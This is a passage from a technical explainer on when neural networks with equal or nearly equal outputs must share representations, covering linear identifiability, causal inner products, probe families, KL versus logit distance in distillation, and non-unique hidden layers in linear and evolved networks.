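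*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that the converse also holds, at least for the parts of the vectors that affect the output. Under the diversity condition those parts are the whole vectors, so we could in principle detect the parallelism from the outputs alone. The proof doesn't require the words to be meaningful, so four random strings could have parallel differences if their probabilities happened to vary together in this way.

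Marconato and colleagues extend the argument to relations between texts. Let $s$ be a text and $q$ a question such as "Is the text written in English?", and write $sq$ for the text followed by the question. A model represents the question linearly if one matrix $B$ and one vector $c$ give $f(sq) = B f(s) + c$ for every text $s$. (Their full definition requires this only in a chosen subspace.) A linear probe on $f(s)$ can then predict the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after reading the question. If $f' = Af$, we get

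$$f'(sq) = A\big(B f(s) + c\big) = (A B A^{-1}) f'(s) + A c$$

so the second model represents the question linearly too. Under the diversity condition, either all models with a given output distribution have the property or none do, hence the paper's title. The theorem doesn't imply that any real model has it. It does mean that if one model has it, the explanation must lie in the output distribution and not in the accidents of one training run.

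Lengths, cosines and perpendicularity have no such guarantee, as the example showed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

This matters for steering, for example when a researcher tries to promote an output by adding its unembedding to the embedding. In the first model of the example, adding $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ gives $(3, 1)$, and the logits go from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 1 and 0. In the second, adding $(1, -1)$ to $(3, 1)$ gives $(4, 0)$, and the logits go from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 0 and 0. The same method lowers the second output's logit only in the second model, although the two models behave identically before the intervention. A steering vector $v$ in the first model has the exact counterpart $Av$ in the second, but unembeddings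 transform by $A^{-\top}$ instead.

Knowing more about the architecture can narrow the choice of $A$. Many recent language models rescale the final vector to a fixed length before the readout. We can count any learned multipliers applied after the rescaling as part of the unembeddings. If two equivalent models of the same width both rescale this way, $A$ must preserve the length of every embedding. If the embeddings are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do this, so the cosines agree. The matrix in the example doesn't preserve length, since it stretches $(2, 1)$ from a length of 2.24 to 3.16.

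### Choosing an inner product

Without such a restriction, calling two concepts perpendicular requires choosing an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose one by adding an assumption about concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. A word's language and its grammatical gender roughly meet this condition. The paper defines a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

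They also assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the components of its unembedding that correspond to two causally separable concepts are statistically independent. These assumptions still allow a range of inner products, from which they pick

$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same idea as a change of coordinates, after which the ordinary dot product measures the new angles. It notes that the output probabilities are the same for any invertible matrix and any shift of the unembeddings that we might have used.

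In the example, this inner product puts the first two unembeddings at 60 degrees in both models. The agreement holds in general because $\Sigma$ changes with the coordinates and exactly cancels the effect of $A$. Multiplying the first unembedding by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a steering vector, $(6, 3)$ in the first model and $(9, 3)$ in the second, that raises the three logits by 6, 3 and 0 in both models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, credits the causal inner product with unifying the geometry of probing and steering.

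But other inner products are just as stable. If we count the first output twice when computing $\Sigma$, perhaps because it is a more common word, the angle is about 55 degrees in both models. We therefore can't determine from behaviour whether 60 or 55 degrees is the real angle, and the choice depends on whether we accept the assumption about concepts. Any three outputs that meet the diversity condition in two dimensions give 60 degrees under the original inner product, so that angle carries no information about these particular outputs.

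### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

The symmetry of the final layer also affects what kind of probe to use. Lee and Kondor argue that if a probe reads some property from one model, the same family of probes should contain one that computes identical scores from any behaviourally equivalent model. Otherwise a property could seem accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another, though the information is the same. They also want the family to be finite-dimensional, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed finite list, so that the probe isn't flexible enough to learn the task by itself.

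They prove that if a family of probes that each output a single number meets these two requirements, it must either contain only the zero function or consist of all polynomials in the hidden coordinates up to some total degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

With one hidden coordinate $t$, a finite-dimensional family of continuous functions that contains every shifted copy of its members can contain only polynomials, exponentials, sine waves, and sums and products of these. If the family must also contain every stretched copy, exponentials are ruled out, because a family with $e^t$ would also need $e^{2t}$, $e^{3t}$ and so on, and no finite-dimensional family contains them all. The same argument rules out sine waves, which leaves only polynomials. No lower degree can be missing, because a family that contains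 $t^2$ must also contain $(t+1)^2 - t^2 = 2t + 1$, and shifting and subtracting again gives a constant.

Several natural families fail the test. Weighted sums of $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ fail because they don't include $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$, which a change of coordinates can produce. Linear probes restricted to ten chosen neurons also fail, because a general change of coordinates mixes those neurons with the rest.

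For a hidden vector with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full degree-2 probe has about 8.4 million. Keeping only a few terms, such as $h_1^2$, would reduce that number, but the number of terms needed would depend on the choice of coordinates, since replacing $h_1$ with $h_1 + h_2$ turns that one term into three. Lee and Kondor instead limit the number of products of linear scores, such as $(v \cdot h)(w \cdot h)$. An invertible linear map changes $v$ and $w$ but still leaves a single product. On a task that depended on agreement between tokens, a probe with one such product beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points in AUROC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

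This classification is a reason to prefer polynomial probes only if affine maps are the relevant symmetry. Lee and Kondor derive that symmetry from the readout, so the derivation applies only to the final layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### When the diversity condition fails

With $K$ possible outputs there are only $K - 1$ independent differences from the reference, so the condition requires at least $M + 1$ outputs. Language models usually have more than enough outputs. For example, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a final vector with at most 1,600 coordinates. Many image classifiers have too few, including the standard ResNet-50, which typically sorts images into 1,000 classes using a final vector with 2,048 coordinates. At least 1,049 dimensions of that vector therefore have no effect on the probabilities.

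Even with enough outputs, their unembeddings might lie in a smaller space. Roeder and colleagues consider this a minor worry for neural networks, because randomly drawn starting weights avoid this with probability 1.

Marconato and colleagues give an example without diversity, in which three outputs have the unembeddings $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The logits are $f_1$, $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, so $f_1$ adds the same amount to each and cancels in the softmax. Adding a rapidly oscillating cosine term to $f_1$ therefore leaves every probability unchanged, but no linear map relates the original embeddings to the new ones. Because $f_1$ could be any function of the input, it could encode whether a photograph was taken indoors in one model and be zero everywhere in the other. A property that can be linearly decoded from one model's embeddings therefore need not be linearly decodable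 from the other's.

Differences in width cause the same problem. We can add a third coordinate to every vector in the two-dimensional example, set it to zero in the unembeddings, and let it take any value in the embeddings. The wider model has the same outputs, but no invertible matrix maps its three-dimensional vectors to the original two-dimensional ones.

Marconato and colleagues therefore prove a theorem that needs neither equal widths nor diversity. They discard whatever can't affect the output. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the span of the embeddings and $\mathcal{G}$ the span of the unembedding differences. The part of an embedding that matters is its projection onto $\mathcal{M}$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the projection of $\mathcal{G}$ onto $\mathcal{F}$. The part of an unembedding difference that matters is its projection onto $\mathcal{N}$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the projection of $\mathcal{F}$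 onto $\mathcal{G}$. For example, if the embeddings span the plane of the first two axes and the unembedding differences span the plane of the first and third, both $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the first axis.

Two models have the same output distribution exactly when these projected vectors correspond under a matching pair of invertible linear maps. The dimension of $\mathcal{M}$, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity, must therefore be the same in both models. This dimension equals the rank of the table of log-odds, which has a row for every input and a column for every output. A model of width 1,024 can have the same outputs as one of width 768 only if at least 256 of its dimensions do not affect the probabilities.

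The all-or-none result holds in this setting only for linear properties that lie within the relevant subspaces. Likewise, if two unembedding differences are parallel in one model, their projections onto $\mathcal{N}$ must be parallel in an equivalent model, but the full differences may not be.

Marconato and colleagues point out that this makes some familiar plots puzzling. Researchers often plot representations with principal component analysis, which shows the directions in which the vectors vary most, and find parallel differences between related words. If models had large arbitrary components outside $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$, those components would dominate the plots and hide the parallels, so they must be small in the models that people have plotted. Perhaps these models meet the diversity condition, or perhaps training tends to produce solutions with small components, among the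 many that give the same behaviour. The theorem is consistent with both explanations.

The theorem would apply directly to trained models if each matched the true distribution of text perfectly, because they would then match each other. Real models can't do this exactly, because a softmax gives every text a nonzero probability and some texts never occur. The theorem also assumes that the models share a vocabulary. Whether nearly equal probabilities are enough is a separate question.

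### Recovering the last layer of a production model

The outputs of a commercial model can reveal part of its final layer to people without access to its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole readout matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to symmetry, for less than $20 in queries. They confirmed that the models' final vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its full readout matrix would cost less than $2,000.

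## Does nearly equal behaviour imply nearly equal representations?

The linear identifiability theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained networks never have. To apply it to them, we need to know whether nearly equal probabilities force the final hidden vectors to be nearly related by an invertible matrix. This depends on how we measure the gap between the probabilities. The gap can be tiny by the measure that training minimizes even when the vectors are far from linearly related. A small gap between the logits does force a nearly linear relation, but that condition is much stronger and also harder to check.

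### The divergence that training minimizes

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give an output $y$ the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ and $p'(y \mid x)$, their divergence on the input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

We then average this over the inputs in the data. The result is zero only if the models agree. It is measured in nats if we use natural logarithms. The formula weights each log-ratio by the output's probability under the first model, so outputs that are improbable under that model contribute little. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the first model and 1 in 1,000,000 under the second adds only about 0.0005 nats.

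Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the correct outputs. This loss equals the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Training makes the divergence small, but not zero.

### Swapping two classes

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. A version of their construction works in two dimensions. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs, trucks and ships. The unembeddings for these classes have length $r$ and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees respectively, and each photograph's embedding is the unit vector in the direction of its class's unembedding. A second model is identical except that the directions for dogs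 and trucks are swapped.

| Class | Embedding in the first model | Embedding in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Dog | $(0, 1)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| Truck | $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Ship | $(0, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ |

No matrix turns the first column of vectors into the second. In the first model the truck vector is the negative of the cat vector, so a linear map that keeps cats at $(1, 0)$ must send trucks to $(-1, 0)$, where the second model has dogs. Adding a constant vector doesn't help. In the first model the cat and truck vectors have the same sum as the dog and ship vectors, and any affine map would preserve that equality, but in the second model the sums are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$.

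For a photograph of a cat, the logits for cat, dog, truck and ship are $r$, 0, $-r$ and 0 in the first model, and $r$, $-r$, 0 and 0 in the second. Only the dog and truck terms contribute to the divergence, which comes to

$$\frac{r\,(1 - e^{-r})}{e^{r} + 2 + e^{-r}} \approx r e^{-r}$$

The other three classes give the same value. The divergence is about 0.00045 nats at $r = 10$ and 0.00000004 nats at $r = 20$. The embeddings do not depend on $r$.

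The two models differ on which class is second most likely. Given a cat, the first model makes "dog" $e^r$ times as likely as "truck", and the second does the reverse. But both give "cat" almost all of the probability, so the KL divergence between them is small. At $r = 10$ the probability of "dog" is about 0.000045 in the first model and 0.000000002 in the second. As $r$ grows, the divergence shrinks, but the two models' logits for "dog" and "truck" move further apart because each differs by $r$.

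A linear probe would detect the difference. In the first model, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, because the two coordinates sum to 1 for cats and dogs and to −1 for trucks and ships. In the second, no straight line can separate them, because cats and dogs lie at opposite ends of one axis and trucks and ships lie at opposite ends of the other.

The construction requires the models to be confident. Suppose the first model splits its probability evenly between cat and dog for a blurred photograph. In the second model, the unembeddings of cat and dog point in opposite directions, so anything that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. Its best approximation is to give each of the four classes a probability of 1/4, which is a divergence of about 0.69 nats from the first model. If such photographs were common, the average divergence could not be small. Ambiguous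 inputs therefore constrain the geometry much more than clear ones do.

### The general theorem

The theorem of Nielsen and colleagues covers representations with two or more dimensions when there are more outputs than dimensions. The diversity condition also requires more outputs than dimensions, so the counterexamples include models to which the exact theorem applies. The construction permutes the unembeddings, moves each input's embedding along with the unembedding of its most probable output, and then lengthens all the unembeddings while keeping the embeddings fixed.

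They also ran this construction numerically in two dimensions, with the unembeddings spaced evenly around a circle. Increasing their length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. To compare the embeddings, they used the mean canonical correlation. This method finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the two sets of vectors are most strongly correlated, and averages the correlations. It gives 1 if an invertible affine map relates the representations. Here it never rose above 0.001. (For the cats and dogs it is 0.5, because the direction that separates cats and ships from dogs and trucks still matches perfectly and the perpendicular one doesn't match at all.)

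It follows that if every input has only one correct label, both models can get as close as we like to zero training loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates. In the four-class example, both losses are about $2e^{-r}$, or 0.00009 at $r = 10$. So even a nearly perfect loss on such data doesn't determine which properties a linear probe can read from the final layer.

### Retrained image classifiers

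Existence proofs don't show whether training ever produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, from different random starting points. In each classifier, a standard ResNet18 network produced two-dimensional embeddings and a second small network produced the unembeddings.

Photographs of the same class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but other clusters changed places. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The models from these two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

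This pair supports the corollary better than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, so they reached similar losses with quite different probabilities. The losses are also high, given that guessing uniformly among ten classes would give a loss of 2.30. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also arranges them around a circle, which limits which classes can be neighbours. A network with hundreds of dimensions may not have this problem.

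In a second experiment, the researchers varied the width of the hidden layers. They drew 20,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and labelled them by angle into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, so that each class covered two opposite slices of the plane. The networks had three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 neurons and a two-dimensional representation, and the researchers trained each configuration from 20 random starts. They kept only the networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy. With six classes, these included 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest.

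Wider networks learned more similar output distributions and representations, and these similarities varied less from pair to pair. Training may therefore favour similar solutions in larger networks, even though a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations. The evidence comes from a toy problem, and only the hidden layers were widened, not the representation being compared.

### The log-likelihood variance distance

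To get a positive theorem, we need a distance that doesn't ignore improbable outputs. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the log-likelihood variance distance. For an output $y$ and a reference output $y_0$, let $s_y$ be the standard deviation over inputs of the log-odds $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$, and let $s'_y$ be the same quantity for the second model. The main term of the distance is the largest value over $y$ of

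$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{s_y} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{s'_y}\right]}$$

or of the same expression with $y_0$ in the two numerators. Another term exchanges the roles of inputs and outputs, and two more with a tiny weight make the whole a proper metric. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the logits, so lengthening the unembeddings can't hide a disagreement. In the numerical experiment this distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

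If the distance between two models with $M$-dimensional representations is at most $\varepsilon$, their representations differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. This difference ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that an invertible affine map relates the representations. The theorem also assumes a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 in two dimensions but about 0.0003 in 1,600 dimensions. The distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

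### The logit distance

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. They first shift each model's unembeddings so that they average zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the resulting lists of logits, the logit distance $d$ satisfies

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \, \| u(x) - u'(x) \|^2$$

In the four-class example, two of the four logits differ by $r$ between the networks for every photograph, so the logit distance $d$ satisfies $d^2 = 2r^2$. At $r = 20$, the distance is about 28, although the KL divergence is only 0.00000004 nats.

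They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

$$1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu}$$

The logits of an $M$-dimensional model can vary in at most $M$ independent directions, and $\mu$ is their variance along the one of these in which they vary least. In the example, $M = 2$ and $\mu = r^2$, so the bound is zero for every $r$, but the true value is 0.5. If the logit distance were $0.2r$, the bound would guarantee a value of at least 0.98.

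Canonical correlation compares the embeddings and the unembeddings separately. Both comparisons can give a perfect score even though the models' probabilities differ, because the matrix that relates the unembeddings need not be the inverse transpose of the one that relates the embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another dissimilarity, which uses the matrix $A$ from the proof of the exact theorem. That proof picks a reference output and $M$ others. When the models disagree, different picks give different matrices, so the new measure combines the errors from all of them. It is zero exactly when the models have equal probabilities, and with $k$ possible outputs it is at most

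$$\sqrt{\frac{2M}{k-1}} \cdot \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value among the matrices of unembedding differences, meaning the smallest factor by which any of them stretches a vector. If two words have almost the same unembedding, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the bound allows a large error. A language model's vocabulary could easily contain such a pair.

Lee and Kondor also report an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation between the hidden vectors. The error in that relation depends on the conditioning of the readout, meaning how unevenly it responds to different directions. Suppose the readout multiplies one hidden coordinate by 0.01 before adding it to the logits. Two models whose logits agree to within 0.01 may then differ by as much as 1 in that coordinate. This problem does not arise when the outputs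 are exactly equal, because a logit difference of zero divided by 0.01 is still zero.

### Can a small KL divergence ever be enough?

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability is too close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues show that if both models always give every output a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1/3, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau} \, \mathrm{KL}$$

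With 50,000 possible tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. The bound then guarantees a logit distance below 1 only if the divergence is below about 0.00000004 nats. Real language models give many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000, which makes the requirement even stricter. A better proof is unlikely to relax it much, since the paper argues that the bound's dependence on $\tau$ is nearly the best possible.

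In the other direction, $d^2$ is always at least twice the KL divergence. Models with close logits therefore have close probabilities, but models with close probabilities need not have close logits.

### Keeping a teacher's concepts

The difference matters for distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimizing the KL divergence. Suppose a linear probe reads some concept from the teacher's embeddings. We can write the probe's weight vector as a weighted sum of the teacher's unembeddings, so the probe's score is the same weighted sum of the teacher's logits, plus a constant. Applying those weights to the student's logits gives a linear probe on the student. If the logits are close and the weights aren't too large, the two probes' scores are also close. Nielsen and colleagues use this to derive a bound on the student's error that is proportional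 to $d^2$.

In the four-class example, the probe for animals is proportional to the sum of the logits for cat and dog. In the second model, the unembeddings for cat and dog cancel, so this sum is zero for every photograph and the probe can't detect animals.

They tested students on three datasets: a synthetic one with seven classes, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and SUB, a set of artificial bird pictures in 33 classes. Each bird picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest, and they trained the SUB teachers so that a linear probe could recover the attribute. They used five teachers per dataset and five students per teacher. The table gives averages for students trained to minimize the KL divergence and for students trained to minimize the squared logit distance.

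| Dataset | Student minimized | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | – | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit distance | 99.9% | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48% | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49% | – | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logit distance | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

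On SUB, the teachers scored 91 per cent on classes and 92 per cent on attributes. The students trained to minimize the KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers, but a linear probe on their embeddings identified the attribute only 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing.

The experiments don't isolate the KL divergence's insensitivity to improbable outputs as cleanly as the theorem does. On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. The latter had therefore not converged to the best match available, and some of the difference in their representations may come from slower optimization. A fairer test would compare students with equal divergences. The experiments also didn't include language models, which have many more improbable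 outputs. Matching all the logits could be harmful there, since a teacher's ranking of absurd continuations may be mostly noise.

### What sampled text can reveal

An observer who sees only a model's sampled outputs learns less than one who sees its probabilities. In the four-class example with $r = 10$, the first model calls a cat a dog about once in 22,000 draws, and the second calls it a truck at the same rate, so an observer with enough samples could tell the models apart. At $r = 20$ the rate falls to about one in 485 million, and in practice the observer would see only "cat".

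Samples can show that two models are not close, if the models clearly differ in how often they give some output. We can also use samples to estimate the log-odds between common outputs. In 10,000 draws, a word with a probability of 1 per cent appears about 100 times, which determines the logarithm of its probability to within about 0.1. But if a word never appears in 10,000 draws, we learn only that its probability is probably below 0.0003. Its logit could be just low enough to explain its absence, or 50 lower than that. Samples alone therefore can't put an upper limit on the logit distance. Strictly speaking, they can't limit the KL divergence either, because a single unseen output can make it large if the second model gives that output a small enough probability.

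The number of samples needed to estimate log-odds depends on the prompt. A word that is almost impossible after one text may be common after another, and if a prompt makes two words likely and about equally probable, we can estimate their log-odds from few samples. In the example, one photograph that looks half like a cat and half like a dog would reveal the swap. But to determine an embedding with 1,600 coordinates up to a linear map, we would need the log-odds of at least 1,601 words after the same text. Even if those words were all equally likely, seeing each about 100 times would take about 160,000 draws. Most texts make only a few words likely, so they would require more.

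Sampling settings affect how easily an observer can distinguish the two models. Many services let the user raise the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 10, the first model with $r = 20$ labels a cat as a dog about 10 per cent of the time and as a truck about 1.4 per cent. The second model has these two rates swapped, so a few hundred draws would distinguish them. Some services instead discard every token below a cut-off before sampling. Repeating a prompt then gives no information about the discarded logits.

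## Can two networks compute the same function with different hidden layers?

Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers, and the layers may differ by more than a change of coordinates. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and must return $x_1$. One network could have the hidden vector $(x_1, 0)$ and another $(x_1, x_2)$, both with the readout $(1, 0)$. Their outputs always agree, but a linear probe can recover $x_2$ only from the second. No invertible map relates the two layers, because the first gives the inputs $(3, 4)$ and $(3, 5)$ the same vector and the second gives them different vectors.

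Braun and colleagues worked out every hidden layer that lets a two-layer linear network fit a dataset as well as possible. Nobody has an equally complete description for nonlinear networks, so most of what we know about them comes from studying particular pairs of networks.

### All the solutions of a linear network

The network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden layer is wide enough not to limit the fit. Braun and colleagues sort input directions into three groups. Some vary in the training data and help to predict the target, some vary but don't help, and some don't vary at all. The first layer must keep the helpful directions distinct. It may pass on the unhelpful ones in almost any way, as long as the readout can cancel their effect. Its weights on the directions that never vary can take any value without affecting the network's behavior on the training data.

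These freedoms leave a continuous set of solutions. Braun and colleagues simulated a random walk within this set, changing the weights in small steps. The hidden activations drifted, while the outputs for the training inputs stayed the same.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the set with a three-weight network. Its hidden neuron has incoming weights $a$ and $b$ and readout weight $c$, and the only training example has input $(1, 0)$ and target 4. The network fits this example exactly if $ac = 4$, whatever $b$ is. The table applies their four types of solution to this case.

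| Type of solution | Extra requirement | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | $ac = 4$, any $b$ |
| Least-squares | Smallest product $W_2 W_1$ | $ac = 4$, $b = 0$ |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden activations and readout weights | $a = c = \pm 2$, any $b$ |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest weights | $a = c = \pm 2$, $b = 0$ |

Here, "smallest" means having the smallest sum of squares. Two general solutions need only agree on the training data, whereas all least-squares solutions compute the same function on every input. Even so, one least-squares solution could have a hidden activation of 2 for the training input, while another could have 800.

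In a larger task, the network had to link items to their positions in a tree of categories, given a random input vector for each item. General and least-squares solutions allowed almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues chose one in which the items formed the outline of an elephant.

Both minimum-norm types fix the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so they fix the dot product between any two items' hidden vectors. For the minimum representation norm, the table of these dot products is the matrix square root of the same table for the outputs. This is because, as in the small example, if the outputs vary with strength $n$ along some direction, the strengths of the hidden layer and the readout must multiply to $n$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both equal $\sqrt{n}$. The tree therefore appears in the hidden layer. For the minimum weight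 norm, the dot products also depend on how similar the input vectors are, so the random inputs partly obscure the tree.

### Decoding and similarity scores

These differences affect the standard tools for comparing networks. During the random walk, a linear decoder trained on the initial hidden layer soon stopped working, although the network's outputs hadn't changed. Neuroscientists have seen similar drift in the activity of animals' neurons while perception and behaviour seem stable. Braun and colleagues point out that such drift need not mean the neurons' function has changed.

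Refitting the decoder doesn't always help. A common way to compare two networks is to predict one's activations from the other's by linear regression. Braun and colleagues did this for pairs of random walks, some with the same function and some with different functions. Pairs with the same function scored slightly higher on average, but the type of solution mattered more. Least-squares solutions predicted even networks with a different function well, because their hidden layers usually retain unhelpful information about the input. Minimum-norm solutions discard that information, so they predicted least-squares solutions poorly even when the function was the same.

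Representational similarity analysis, another common method, computes how similar each network's representations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' tables of similarities. The correlation stayed constant when both networks had minimum-norm solutions. When either had a least-squares solution, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The two types of minimum-norm solution did not match each other perfectly even when they computed the same function. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different functions, unless we know which type of solution each network has.

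### Which solutions does noise favour?

Researchers often find similar hidden layers even though many different ones are possible. In linear networks, good generalization can't explain this similarity, because the error on new data depends only on the product $W_2 W_1$ and is the same however that product is split into layers.

The same is true of robustness to noise in the inputs. If we add noise $e_1$ and $e_2$ to the two inputs of the three-weight network, the output changes by $4e_1 + cb\,e_2$. Setting $b$ to zero removes the second term, but no choice of $a$ and $c$ with $ac = 4$ affects the first. Braun and colleagues prove that input noise always favours the least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers remain almost arbitrary.

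The effect of weight noise on the output does depend on the split between $a$ and $c$. If $a = c = 2$ and each weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output for the training input has a standard deviation of about 0.28. If $a = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, it is about 0.80, because the network multiplies the noise in $c$ by 8. In general, only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimize the expected error under such noise. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, instead favours the solutions with minimum weight norm. Selecting for robustness to noise or for small weights fixes the hidden layer's geometry, but the resulting geometries can differ.

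The analysis doesn't cover which solution training reaches without such a pressure. Braun and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be implicitly biased toward small norms, which would help explain why separately trained networks often have similar internal representations.

The researchers also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognized handwritten digits. They altered one network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a table, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image, but the probabilities it assigned to the digits could change. In other networks, they duplicated neurons, rescaled them, or added neurons with zero outgoing weights, all of which leave the function exactly unchanged. These changes could also make the similarities between the hidden activations for different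 inputs unrelated to the task. As in the linear case, the altered networks lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues constructed their unusual hidden layers deliberately, whereas Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks produced by two different search processes. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each hidden neuron also has one activation per pixel, so we can display all its activations as a picture.

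The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received mutated offspring. The algorithm started with small networks and gradually added neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, but over many generations users arrived at a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. Each of the 100,000 training steps used all 65,536 pixels of a 256-by-256 picture.

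In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the hidden patterns are asymmetric patchworks with much fine detail that doesn't resemble a skull, and the left and right sides match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's representation unified and factored, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

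Shahverdi and colleagues prove that a symmetric function implies symmetric layers if the symmetry is exact and the weights are identifiable. Their theorem does not apply to the trained network, because the skull is only roughly symmetric and the converted layers contain neurons that pass their input on unchanged. A layer with several such neurons allows the same mixing as a linear network, so its weights are not identifiable.

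Changing the weights makes the internal difference visible in the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights of the evolved network, the mouth opened or one eye winked, and the rest of the skull stayed intact. Varying a weight of the trained network distorted the whole picture and almost always broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one the stem's colour changes with the background. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. In the three-weight network, raising $c$ by 1 likewise adds 2 to the output if $a = 2$ and 8 if $a = 8$.

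Kumar and colleagues describe the two skulls as effectively identical, citing the pictures themselves and the training loss. This evidence shows near-equality on a grid of pixels but doesn't prove equality at every point of the plane. Identical pictures also don't guarantee identical outputs. For example, the drawing program takes the absolute value of the brightness, so outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same pixel. Small differences in the function could in principle cause some of the internal difference, but they are unlikely to explain a contrast this large.

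### Objections to the skull comparison

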